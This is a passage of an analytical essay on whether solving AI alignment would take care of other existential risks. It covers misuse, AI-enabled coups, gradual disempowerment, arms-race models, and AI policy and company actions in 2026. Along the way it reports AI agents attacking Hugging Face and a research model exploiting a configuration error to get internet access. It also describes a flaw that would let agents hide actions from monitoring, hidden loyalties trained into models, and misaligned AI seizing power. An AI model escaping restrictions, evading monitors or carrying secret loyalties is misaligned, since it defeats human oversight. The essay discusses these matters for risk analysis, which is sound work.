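A catastrophe that humanity could survive is much more likely to happen before advanced AI than one it couldn't. A nuclear war, for example, might delay advanced AI by decades, or frighten governments into building it less carefully. Defenders of the argument can accept this and treat preventing such a war as part of preparing for AI, but then they can't say that other problems should wait until people have solved alignment.

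### Whether other defences would be useless

For the second premise to hold, misaligned AI must cause a catastrophe however well people have dealt with everything else. In his 2008 chapter, Yudkowsky imagines an AI that works out how proteins fold and uses proteins to build its first simple machines, perhaps within a week. If people block one route to power, he expects the AI to choose another. A system much more intelligent than everyone trying to stop it could probably do so.

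An advanced AI that only matched the best humans might have few ways to cause a catastrophe. It would have more trouble making a pathogen if laboratories checked every order for synthetic DNA, and more trouble copying itself if the world's computers were harder to break into. These measures would also reduce the danger from human attackers. Work on other risks can therefore lower the chance that a misaligned system causes a catastrophe, even if it doesn't make the system aligned.

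A defender would reply that such measures hold only until someone builds a stronger system. That is a good reply if people learn nothing from the weaker one. But if they catch it and find out what went wrong, the time they gained may allow them to align its successor. The premise is therefore much more plausible for superintelligence than for the first advanced AI.

### Whether AI would raise other risks first

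An AI might help a terrorist design a virus years before anyone has used AI to protect eight billion people from viruses. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists bioweapons, drone swarms and nanotechnology among the dangers that very rapid AI progress could bring, and unprecedented tools for cooperation and competent government among the possible benefits. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Order of AI Risks Matters* (2023) makes a broader version of the objection. Once AI is better than every human expert, people could copy it into billions of artificial workers, and even before superintelligence exists, the upheaval might break the institutions that everyone relies on to manage later risks.

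Whether this defeats the third premise depends on how large the increase is and how long it lasts. Ord puts the risk from engineered pandemics at 3.3% per century. If advanced AI doubled the yearly risk for twenty years and then removed it, the total for the century would be 1.3%, so people would still be much safer than without AI. If AI instead made the risk five times as high for those twenty years, the total would be 3.3%, the same as without AI this century.

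Defenders can therefore accept that AI could make things worse at first, but they need to show that the danger would be short or mild enough and that protection would follow. The experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel don't seem to expect AI to provide much protection against catastrophes this century, though it might do more to prevent extinction than to prevent smaller disasters.

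### Whether owners would ask for safety

The owners of an aligned system may not want to use it to prevent existential catastrophes. Some governments already fund research on dangerous viruses that could escape from a laboratory, even though they have clever advisers who could warn them of the risk. Technology companies employ brilliant scientists but mostly ask them to cure diseases or make profitable products. Owners with the same priorities could use a superintelligence in the same way.

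Even an owner who asked an AI system for safety might reject its plan. If the system recommended a worldwide campaign of persuasion as the best way to prevent a catastrophe, many people would be horrified and tell it to try something milder. McAleese thinks if almost anyone could build a weapon capable of ending humanity, preventing this might require universal surveillance. An owner could have good reasons to refuse that, including the danger of giving anyone so much power.

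A defender of the argument can reply that the people who control AI want to stay alive. Today, protection against unlikely disasters has to compete with other work for scarce experts. A superintelligence could do both, so its owners would lose little by asking it for protection. This reply is convincing for asteroids and laboratory accidents, which benefit nobody, but less convincing for weapons, because a government may want to keep its own while everyone else's are removed.

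Bostrom's early paper describes a related failure, in which the creators build a superintelligence to serve only themselves. He counts this as a failure to give the system the right goal, which he thought should be benevolence towards all humans and probably many other creatures. An AI with that goal might protect people without being asked. But aligning AI with what is good for everyone is a much bigger task than making it obey its owners, and we can't assume that work on the smaller task will bring the benefits of the bigger one.

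### Whether many aligned systems would keep the peace

Yudkowsky's reasoning relies partly on what he calls a first-mover effect, in which the future depends mainly on the first mind to pass some threshold of intelligence. If that mind is aligned, it can protect the world from whatever comes later. McAleese similarly suggests that the first aligned superintelligence could make later misaligned ones unlikely to do much harm. Neither argument works if no system or group gets far enough ahead of the others to do this.

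Several governments might instead have aligned systems of about equal ability, each working for its own side. Two governments may both prefer a world without an arms race and still keep building weapons, because each fears being the only one to stop. A more intelligent adviser can't remove that fear unless it finds a way to make promises trustworthy. AI might also make the situation more dangerous. In an early paper, Bostrom expected superintelligence to develop weapons that could probably disarm a nuclear power safely. A government that expected a rival to get such weapons might attack while it still could.

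The risk of misalignment might also recur in this world, because competing groups would keep building new systems. If each new generation had a 2% chance of ending in catastrophe, the chance of a catastrophe within ten generations would be about 18%. Yudkowsky compares a world that depends on everyone getting it right to dealing cards from a deck, where the ace of clubs eventually comes up.

Defence may also fall behind attack. Yudkowsky himself notes that people invented guns centuries before bulletproof vests and used smallpox in war before they had a vaccine. Nobody has found a shield against a nuclear explosion, so countries rely on the threat of retaliation. Giving both sides equally good AI might not help, because an attacker may need to find only one weak point, while a defender has to protect them all.

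Defenders of the subsumption argument have some good replies. AI could help governments check whether rivals are keeping an agreement, and large states would probably have far more computing power than any terrorist group. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues argued that AI smarter than humans could avert the long-term danger from nuclear weapons. But they also thought a treaty restricting AI itself would be hard to enforce, and powerful AI held by many different groups would make it even harder for governments to trust each other.

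A single dominant system could end the arms race and stop attackers before they finish a weapon, but everyone's safety would then depend on what its owners wanted. With many systems, no owner would have that much power, but governments would still have to avoid war. The third premise therefore holds only if, in addition to alignment, either owners use overwhelming power well or rivals cooperate.

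### AI as the largest influence on other risks

A weaker version of the argument survives these objections. Advanced AI will probably do more than any other single development to raise or lower the other existential risks, and people can't safely rely on it to lower those risks unless they can align it. But solving alignment would not ensure that people use AI for protection. The other risks could also end humanity before AI removes them, or while its arrival is making them worse.

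On Ord's figures, this version still makes alignment extremely valuable. Suppose advanced AI arrives halfway through the century with a 10% misalignment risk, and the other risks add 1.8% before it arrives and 1.8% after. Solving alignment would raise humanity's chance of surviving the century by 9.6 percentage points, even if aligned AI did nothing about the other risks. Removing them all would add another 1.8 points. Within this century, most of the value of alignment comes from avoiding an AI catastrophe, and the subsumption argument adds fairly little. It adds far more over thousands of years because, on Thorstad's result, humanity can expect a very long future only if the risk in later centuries becomes very low.

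The weaker version also changes which work on other risks looks worthwhile. If advanced AI may arrive within twenty years, an asteroid defence that takes sixty years to build is a poor investment, since by then humanity will probably either have AI that can help build it or have been destroyed by AI. A system for detecting new pathogens is a much better investment if it could be ready in three years. It would protect people before advanced AI arrives, and it could be most useful just afterwards, if AI has made pathogens easier to design but nobody has yet used AI to build better defences.

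## Dangers from AI that alignment would not remove

If every advanced AI system did exactly what its operator wanted, none would seize power for itself, but people could still use these systems to do terrible things or cause harm unintentionally. Anyone who puts alignment first has to show that these dangers are smaller than those of misalignment, or that people could deal with them after solving alignment.

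### Mass harm on request

Few people want to end the world, and most who have tried did it badly. *ASI existential risk* (Nielsen, 2025) describes the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, whose leaders moved from predicting the apocalypse to trying to cause it after 1990. The cult had more than 10,000 recruits, some with scientific training. According to one historian, police found enough of the nerve agent sarin to kill over four million people, but the cult's attacks killed dozens. An obedient AI could supply much of the competence that the cult lacked.

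Nielsen worries most about what he calls a "recipe for ruin", a technology that is cheap and easy to make and could kill more than 90% of humanity. Nobody knows of one, but one may exist. Human scientists might take centuries to find it, or might never do so. AI that speeds up all of science could find it much sooner, and could then help people with little training use it.

Besides engineered pathogens, Nielsen considers homemade nuclear weapons. Ted Taylor, a leading American bomb designer, told the writer John McPhee about a design "so simple that I just don't want to describe it". After McPhee published the remark, at least two people worked out plausible designs. As far as anyone knows, nobody has built such a bomb, perhaps because plutonium and enriched uranium are hard to get. So governments can sometimes prevent a disaster by guarding the materials, even after the knowledge has spread.

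Societies can also live with some cheap means of destruction, such as fire, which anyone can start for free. Nielsen cites an estimate that the United States spent $273 billion on fire protection in 2014 and still lost $55 billion to fire. But people have had thousands of years to develop fire protection, and they might have only a few years to prepare for a weapon that AI helped someone invent.

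Developers can make a system follow their rules, so that it refuses a user who asks for a weapon, but this works only while the rules stay in place. The biologist Kevin Esvelt and his colleagues retrained an openly available model for only a few hundred dollars, making it far more helpful with pandemic agents. Armies may also want systems that never refuse. If many groups can build or modify advanced AI, solving alignment gives each group a system that obeys whatever rules that group chooses.

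### Seizure of power by a small group

Would-be dictators have always needed soldiers willing to fire on crowds, officials to carry out orders, and engineers to keep the electricity on. Any of them can refuse, and the fear that they will is one reason leaders don't attempt coups more often. In *AI-enabled coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could remove this obstacle by doing these people's work.

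"AI-Enabled Coups" describes several ways a small group could use AI to seize power. A head of state could openly replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey no one else. An executive at an AI company could secretly train systems to be loyal to the executive, sell them to the army and wait until the army depended on them. Those systems might pass the loyalty on to successors they helped build. Or a small group could have sole use of AI far better than anyone else's at strategy, hacking and weapons design.

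Alignment in the narrow sense would make the first and third of these easier, because a coup depends on soldiers who follow orders. Its effect on secret loyalties is less clear. To the army, a hidden loyalty to an executive is a form of misalignment, so methods for detecting hidden goals could expose it. But the executive also needs reliable training methods to create that loyalty.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want AI systems to refuse to help with coups, whoever gives the orders. They also want developers to let several institutions use the most powerful systems and to let outsiders check the systems for secret loyalties. The first measure is itself a kind of alignment, but with the law instead of the operator, so a developer who aimed only at obedience would not achieve it.

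A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* points out that a human coup could also help misaligned AI take over. The plotters would have to trust their AI systems to seize power, and they couldn't easily use other people to control those systems. If the systems took over a country and then handed it to the plotters, that would be good evidence that alignment was working, but if they kept it, the plotters would have caused the catastrophe that alignment is supposed to prevent. Measures against coups may therefore also reduce the risk from misalignment.

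### Gradual loss of human influence

People could also lose control without anyone trying to take it from them. Kulveit and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that economies and governments serve people reasonably well partly because they need people. Companies need workers and customers, while states need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. AI could weaken this dependence step by step:

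1. Companies replace workers with AI because it is cheaper or better. Each decision makes sense for the company that takes it.
2. Workers lose income and can no longer put pressure on employers by going on strike.
3. Governments collect more of their taxes from AI companies and less from wages. If machines also do the work of police and officials, governments have less reason to care whether citizens cooperate.
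4. AI produces more of what people read and watch, so it has more influence over what they want.
5. Companies use their wealth to win laws that favour further automation, and people have less power to resist than they had at the start.

*Gradual Disempowerment* treats the result as a possible existential catastrophe that doesn't depend on hostile AI or on any one breakthrough. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes the end of the economic part of the scenario, in which people can't find paid work or afford what they need to survive. It concludes that much of the protection would have to come from managing how society adopts AI and ensuring that people's needs are met.

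Aligned systems wouldn't necessarily stop companies from automating jobs, because a manager who asks for lower costs would get them. The system might warn that everyone will be worse off if all companies automate, but a manager who holds back while competitors automate may lose business to them and won't save many jobs.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of these scenarios, argues that they all assume AI progress will continue without interruption while people lose power. That assumption is doubtful, because mass unemployment would probably anger voters while their votes still counted, and they might elect a government that slowed automation or shared out the profits. People who don't work can still have plenty of political influence, as pensioners already do.

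Kulveit and colleagues have a good answer to the example of pensioners, which is that pensioners live in states that still depend on other people's work and consent. Nobody knows how long voting rights would survive in a state that didn't depend on anyone's. But the first round of job losses would come long before that stage, and people would have many chances to respond in between. Gradual disempowerment is most worrying if each loss is too small to provoke a response.

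### Survival with most of the value lost

Humanity might avoid every catastrophe described so far and still do badly. In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) express the expected value of the future as the product of two quantities. Surviving is the probability of avoiding a future with almost no value this century. Flourishing is the expected value of the future if humanity survives, measured against the best future people could feasibly achieve.

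The philosopher William MacAskill concludes in Forethought's *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?* that more is at stake in flourishing than in survival. Suppose humanity has an 80% chance of surviving, and that if it survives, the future will on average be worth 10% of the best possible one. The expected value of the future is then 8% of the best possible. Removing every risk to survival would raise that to 10%. Raising the value of the future if we survive from 10% to 12.5% would do just as much good, and raising it to 50% would bring the total to 40%.

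Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that a world without war or poverty could still achieve as little as 10% of the possible value, because people may have to get many things right at once. If a future's value is the product of ten factors and people achieve 80% of what is possible on each, the total is only 11%. A single serious mistake can also lose most of the value. For example, a rich and peaceful civilisation might treat animals or conscious machines terribly and never realise that it was doing anything wrong.

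Aligned AI would help a civilisation pursue its goals even if those goals were mistaken. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* considers whether people would discover what is truly good and pursue it, or at least reach a good outcome by bargaining. It argues that humanity is unlikely to reach a good outcome if nobody cares about reaching it, just as a ship is unlikely to reach an island if nobody on board cares about getting there.

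The numbers depend heavily on the model. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* objects that the model's factors range only from zero to one, although a future full of suffering could be worse than no future. It adds that if there were hundreds of factors, the average future might be worth 10^-20 of the best one. Almost any work on flourishing would then look more important than work on survival, even if it achieved very little. This is a reason to distrust the model, at least for setting priorities.

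Life also needn't be miserable in a future that achieves only a low percentage of what is possible. In *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, Moorhouse says that even today's world with all the harm removed might achieve only a tiny fraction. Many people would be delighted with that world and wouldn't consider it a near-catastrophe.

Nobody knows how to raise Flourishing by 2.5 percentage points. MacAskill calls doubts about tractability the strongest argument against his view, according to *Summary of William MacAskill's "Better Futures"*. He suggests aiming for a temporary state of society from which people could work out how to reach a very good future. People would have to remain in control to do that, so his proposal is a reason to work on alignment as well as on other ways to improve the future.

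### Nielsen's case against alignment work

Nielsen thinks some alignment research has made catastrophe more likely. His main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a system to give answers that people rate highly. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, began developing the method in the mid-2010s. Earlier chatbots were often offensive, and the method helped make ChatGPT polite enough for a mass market. ChatGPT's success then drew huge amounts of money and talent into building more powerful AI.

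Nielsen expects this to happen repeatedly. Alignment makes a system easier to sell, sales pay for more capable systems, and armies or criminals adapt the same techniques to build versions with fewer restrictions. He calls alignment "market-supplied safety" because companies will pay for it whether or not anyone else does. He would therefore have the next researcher work on things companies don't pay for, such as governance, defences against dangerous technology, or a slowdown. He believes that many people working on alignment at OpenAI and Anthropic have made extinction or something similarly bad more likely, though he says he desperately hopes he is wrong.

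The downside he describes is real, but its size depends on how much preparation time the work takes away. McAleese guesses that a year of preparation removes one percentage point of AI risk. If so, a technique that brings superintelligence forward by a year is worthwhile only if it reduces the risk by more than one point. A technique that solves much of the alignment problem could do that fairly easily, but one that mostly makes chatbots polite is unlikely to. Some alignment work might also slow companies down, such as a test that exposes a hidden goal and gives them a reason to delay a release.

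Defenders of alignment reply that it is the most direct way to work toward a good outcome. They see slowing AI down or improving defences as only temporary measures until there is an aligned superintelligence, whose makers might be able to teach it never to develop technology that human institutions can't handle. Defences against dangerous inventions also wouldn't be enough without alignment, because if AI systems ran most of the world's robots and infrastructure, they could cut people off from food and power without inventing anything.

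Steve Byrnes, an AI safety researcher and a colleague of Nielsen's at the Astera Institute, made the related objection that if one superintelligence is going to dominate the world, people surely need to concentrate on aligning it. Nielsen accepts that alignment would then be a goal, but calls it a subsidiary one and thinks companies will probably always do a good job of supplying alignment.

Nielsen's last claim is the weakest part of his argument. Companies have a strong commercial reason to make AI behave well in front of customers. They have much less reason to find out how it would behave once it was able to take over, because customers can't see that and the harm would fall on everyone. So the market could easily supply plenty of alignment work but very little of the kind that prevents a catastrophe. Nielsen's argument is a good reason to choose alignment research carefully, but it doesn't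 show that an additional researcher should avoid the subject.

### How experts compare the dangers

For *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the MIT AI Risk Initiative asked 272 experts from universities, companies, governments and AI safety institutes to compare 24 dangers from AI. They estimated how likely each danger was to cause harm of different severities, from negligible to catastrophic, within five years. Catastrophic harm could mean over a million deaths, over $100 billion in damage, or something less measurable, such as the collapse of democratic norms.

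They answered for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", governments and organisations add no new measures against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they take practical, cost-effective ones. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, give these average probabilities of catastrophic harm by 2030:

| Danger | Business as usual | With pragmatic mitigations |
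|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
| Centralisation of power | 18% | 11% |
| Misalignment | about 17% | 9% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

In the first scenario, 18 of the 24 dangers reached at least 10%. In the second, five stayed above 10%, including environmental harm and inequality, but misalignment did not. The researchers asked everyone to name the three dangers that worried them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8%, followed by centralisation of power with 23.5%. Misalignment was not in the top five.

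These experts don't regard misalignment as by far the greatest danger, at least before 2030. But the survey can't show that it is less dangerous than the others. The 95% confidence interval for centralisation of power runs from about 12% to 25%, so its one-point lead over misalignment is very weak evidence of a real difference. The top row, "dangerous capabilities", also includes harm done by misaligned systems, so some of that risk comes from misalignment too.

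The experts may be unusually worried, because some nominated themselves and each rated the severity only of dangers they knew about. That left between 34 and 163 raters for each danger. The definition of catastrophe they used is also a poor guide to permanent losses. It put "authoritarian lock-in" on the same level as a million deaths, although Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that it might belong with more than 100 million deaths. Someone who cares mostly about humanity's long-term future would rank it as even worse.

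### Whether people could still correct course

Those who think alignment is the greatest problem can accept that all these dangers are real. They argue that people who still control their AI can notice a mistake and fix it. If automation leaves people poor, a government can tax AI companies and share out the money. If a civilisation has been treating animals badly, it can learn to treat them better. But a misaligned superintelligence would prevent people from correcting it. Aligning AI first would therefore keep the other problems solvable.

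This argument is convincing for wasted potential and for the early stages of gradual disempowerment. It does not hold for a weapon that kills everyone, because nobody would be left to learn from the mistake. A permanent dictatorship is a harder case, since people would survive and the AI would still be under human control.

Past dictatorships have ended when the ruler died, when the army or the ruler's associates turned against them, when the population revolted, or when another country defeated them. A dictator with obedient AI might be safe from most of these. AI soldiers wouldn't change sides, and AI police could watch everyone for signs of revolt. If the regime ruled the whole world, there would be no foreign army to defeat it. The ruler could order the systems to enforce the same laws after the ruler's death, and perfectly aligned systems would obey.

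The defence therefore fails in this case, because alignment would leave only one person able to correct the mistake, and nobody could force that person to do it. The future might still be better than under an AI with no interest in humans, since a human ruler could change their mind and would probably value some things that other people value.

Solving alignment would probably still be worthwhile. Suppose there is a 10% chance that misaligned AI takes permanent control and destroys all the value of the future. Solving alignment would leave people in charge in those cases. If 30% of them then led to a permanent dictatorship that destroyed 80% of the future's value, the expected loss from those cases would fall from 10% of the future's value to 2.4%. Reliable AI might also encourage coups in the other 90% of cases. To cancel the gain, it would have to raise the chance of such a dictatorship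 in those cases by nearly 11 percentage points. A smaller rise would be enough if the dictatorship were worse than extinction, for instance because it kept billions of people in misery.

The possibility of a permanent dictatorship affects the order in which people should tackle AI's problems more than it affects the value of alignment. Many of AI's other problems can wait until it is aligned, but protections against coups have to be in place before anyone has an army of obedient machines.

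## Why institutions are said to respond inadequately

Companies and governments have to choose to pay for protections against coups, tests for hidden goals and delays to risky releases. People who call alignment humanity's greatest problem generally expect these institutions to spend too little. If that expectation is wrong, alignment needs no special priority, however dangerous misaligned AI may be.

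### How sensible people produce bad results

Yudkowsky developed a theory of such failures in the book *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017). He calls a part of society inadequate at a task if easy and obvious improvements remain available but nobody makes them. The inadequacy is structural if it results from how people's incentives and knowledge fit together, so that replacing the people with kinder or cleverer ones would change little.

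Yudkowsky's main example is a liquid that American hospitals fed through a drip to babies who couldn't digest food. For decades its fat came from soybean oil, and many of the babies suffered liver damage. In a trial he cites, 37% of the babies on soybean oil died or needed a liver transplant, compared with 9% of those who received fish oil. Even so, it was illegal for years to sell the fish-oil version across state lines.

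Yudkowsky sorts the causes of such failures into three groups:

- **Misplaced costs.** The people who decide don't suffer if they decide badly. A scientist who ran a large trial to confirm the danger of soybean oil would have gained little, because journals prefer new discoveries.
- **Missing information.** The people who decide can't learn what others know. Most people who heard about the babies heard one alarm among hundreds and couldn't tell which alarms were true.
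- **Failed coordination.** Everyone would be better off if they all changed together, but nobody gains by changing alone. People stay on a poor website for classified advertisements because the buyers and sellers are there, and whoever leaves first finds an empty site.

An inadequate response doesn't necessarily mean that people don't care. In *Living in an Inadequate World*, a chapter of the book, Yudkowsky (2017) considers whether indifference could explain the case of the babies' parents. Some of them drove for hours every month to get the fish-oil version from a hospital in Boston, which is hard to explain if they were indifferent. Similarly, several AI executives signed the 2023 statement on extinction and went on building more powerful systems. They may not have meant it, but someone who did could have acted the same way.

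### The same causes in AI

Suppose a company expects to earn $10 billion from a system that has a one in 10,000 chance of killing everyone. The expected toll is 800,000 deaths, and the chief executive's share of that toll is one eight-billionth. The executive's own risk of death is one in 10,000, about the same as an average American's risk of dying on the roads in a year. Many people would accept that risk for far less than $10 billion. Politicians have a different problem, because voters never see a catastrophe that rules prevented but may well notice the jobs or cheap services they lose because of the rules.

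Outsiders lack information about AI systems because the companies that build them know the most about them and have commercial reasons to keep that knowledge secret. Even when companies speak openly, outsiders have trouble knowing what to believe. A buyer can't trust a used-car dealer who promises that a car is sound, because a dealer with a bad car would promise the same. Similarly, an AI executive who warns that the technology could end the world may be sincere, may be advertising how powerful the product is, or may want rules that would burden smaller rivals.

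Governments know less about each other's AI than about each other's planes or missiles. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that nobody can count AI the way they count those weapons, and that measurements of what it can do are often wrong. They also expect policymakers with no experience of superintelligence to dismiss it as science fiction.

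A company that slows down to be careful may let a careless one take the lead. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this coordination problem mathematically.

### A race between two developers

In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and some maximum µ, and then chooses a level of precautions s between 0 (none) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its precautions, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

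A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the rival. At e = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two developers, with µ = 1 and e = 1, both take 80% precautions, and neither knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If one goes down to 79%, its chance of winning rises by one percentage point, and a win is worth 0.8, so it gains 0.008. But it would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases the risk of disaster is now a point higher, so it loses 0.005. It therefore cuts its precautions, and so does its rival. They stop at 50%, where the gain and the loss from a further cut are both 0.005. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither developer can do better by changing alone, and the chance of disaster is 50%. Both would have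 preferred to stay at 100%, where each had an even chance of winning safely.

With n teams that know nothing about capabilities, the same reasoning gives

s = µ/(en), or complete safety if µ is at least en.

More teams make the race more dangerous because each team is less likely to win, so it has less to lose by making a win riskier. With five teams, precautions fall to 20%.

Now suppose both developers know that one has a capability of 0.7 and the other 0.5. If e is 1, the weaker developer would rather win with almost no precautions, which would give it a score of 0.5, than lose. To stay ahead, the leader can take precautions of only 0.2, so the chance of disaster is 80%. If e is 0.5, the weaker developer has less reason to try to win. The leader can take precautions of 0.4, because at that level its rival would gain nothing by overtaking it. In general, the leader's precautions equal its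 lead divided by e, up to a maximum of 1.

A big lead therefore makes for a careful winner, but leads are usually small. Two random capabilities between 0 and 1 differ by a third on average, so with e = 1 the average risk is 67%, compared with 50% when nobody knows anything. These are the risks in several versions of the race:

| Race | Nobody knows any capabilities | Everyone knows all capabilities |
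|---|---|---|
| Two developers, e = 1 | 50% | 67% |
| Five developers, e = 1 | 80% | 83% |
| Two developers, e = 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
| Two developers, e = 1, precautions cost half as much speed | 0% | 42% |

More teams don't always increase the risk. In one case Armstrong and colleagues model, each team knows only its own capability. Weak teams then take the risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when it has more competitors. If e is 0.5 and µ is 4, so that capability matters much more than skimping on safety, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 4.7% to 4.0%.

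An enmity of 1 is extreme when the disaster is human extinction, because few people can believe that losing to a competitor would be just as bad. But the race is dangerous even with milder enmity. If a rival's success is only a tenth as bad as a disaster, two developers who know each other's capabilities still face about a 10% risk of disaster, because some races are very close.

The model also assumes that any team can make its AI completely safe if it is willing to go slowly enough. Nobody knows how to do that with superintelligence, so the model covers only the part of the problem that better agreements would solve. In the model, alignment research helps by reducing how much precautions slow development. As the table shows, halving that slowdown helps as much as halving the enmity between two developers. Anyone who blames the danger mostly on racing therefore has about as much reason to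 work on trust between developers as on alignment.

### What companies did in 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, as Semafor (2026) reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Under the new policy, it would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This rule is very close to the one in the race model, in which the leader's precautions depend on the size of its lead. The decision may have been right for Anthropic, since a pause by one careful company could leave less careful developers with the most advanced AI. If so, it supports the charge of structural inadequacy, because sensible companies would be abandoning precautions they would all like to keep.

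After its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks, according to *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (Axios, 2026). It paused again in September, when a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI also dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably kept to what its users authorised, according to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026). No law required these decisions, and each put OpenAI at a disadvantage against its rivals. A strict version of the race argument, in which no company ever accepts such a disadvantage voluntarily, is therefore false.

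The pauses were short, however. *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that training restarted on 1 October. *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, 2026) dates the September incident to the 20th, so the second pause lasted at most eleven days. During that time, OpenAI blocked internet access, had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and fixed the flaws they found. These changes improved security, but OpenAI alone decided how to respond to a danger it had created, while its competitors kept working.

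In a pilot review earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, found several weaknesses that OpenAI had missed in its internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the reviewers it had patched everything that affected its production safeguards, but The Straits Times notes that they had not verified the fixes. The review suggests that missing information is a problem inside companies as well as outside them, and that outside review is a fairly easy remedy.

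More outsiders may soon be able to inspect AI companies' work. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedding independent evaluators, and OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to match this, according to *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion* (ANI, 2026). In the race model, knowledge about rivals' capabilities makes the race more dangerous. An evaluator who could confirm that a rival was taking precautions, without revealing how far ahead it was, would make it easier for both companies to keep taking them. However, an evaluator who finds a danger still can't stop a release unless a law or a contract gives them that power.

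### What governments did in 2026

In early 2025, critics could fairly say that no government was regulating the risk of extinction. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) complained that existing rules dealt piecemeal with privacy, consumer safety and discrimination. President Trump had revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI, and California's governor had vetoed a bill aimed at catastrophic harm. The paper argued that international law already obliges states to act. Under the precautionary principle, governments shouldn't wait for scientific certainty before preventing serious and irreversible harm, and human rights law requires them to protect life. Even if the argument is sound, no court could easily make the United States or China comply.

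Druzin and colleagues also objected that the European Union's AI Act doesn't directly address extinction. Its wording still doesn't, but their objection has been weaker since August 2026, when the European Commission became able to enforce the Act's rules on the most capable general-purpose models. Developers of these models must assess and reduce "systemic risks", which the accompanying code of practice says include loss of control. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is more, and can have a model withdrawn from the European market. A company with a turnover of $50 billion might accept a $1.5 billion fine to win a race, but losing the European market would hurt it much more. However, the rules mainly cover models that companies offer to Europeans, and the model that got out in September was a research model that OpenAI hadn't released.

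The United States has relied more on promises, although Illinois has passed a law on audits of AI developers. On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a White House accord. The Associated Press (2026) reports in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. It doesn't change what each company gains by cutting corners while the others comply. It could still help if the auditors are good, because companies that can see each other complying have less to fear from complying themselves.

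The United States and China have gone further in talking about AI than in making commitments. In September the two governments agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which was to meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to use it to share good practice on testing advanced models before release, and to set up a direct channel for warning each other about serious incidents. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) adds that Trump was reluctant to introduce new guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead.

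Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for the two countries to make sure that AI always stays under human control, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump opposed global rules that might constrain the technology. The two leaders promised more cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. Three days before the meeting, the US government had restricted remote access to certain advanced chips, and CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) lists the new curbs among what could strain relations again.

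In the race model, chip restrictions may improve safety by widening America's lead, which lets its developers take more precautions, but they may also reduce safety by increasing enmity. If the lead doubles from 0.2 to 0.4 while enmity stays at 0.5, the leader's precautions rise from 40% to 80%. If enmity also doubles, precautions stay at 40%.

Rendall and colleagues think the United States risks creating the race it fears. They write that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, while a US congressional commission recommended in 2024 that the government start a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach human-level AI first. States in this position face a security dilemma, in which each state's efforts to protect itself make the other feel less safe. Rendall and colleagues want the United States to improve safety both on its own and through cooperation, and to avoid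 provoking China. They could be wrong about Chinese intentions, since a government that meant to race would have good reasons to hide it. But some of the precautions they favour, such as better security against runaway agents, would be worthwhile either way.

By late November, governments had a channel for talks and one large regulator with real powers, but no binding limit on how fast or carelessly anyone could build superintelligence.

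### The ozone layer and Covid

Governments have solved a global coordination problem before. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases common in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone that shields life from ultraviolet light. British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, and two years later governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol. They first planned to halve production of the main CFCs, then amended the protocol to ban them almost entirely. Every member of the United Nations has joined, and scientists expect the ozone over most of the world to recover to its 1980 level by about 2040.

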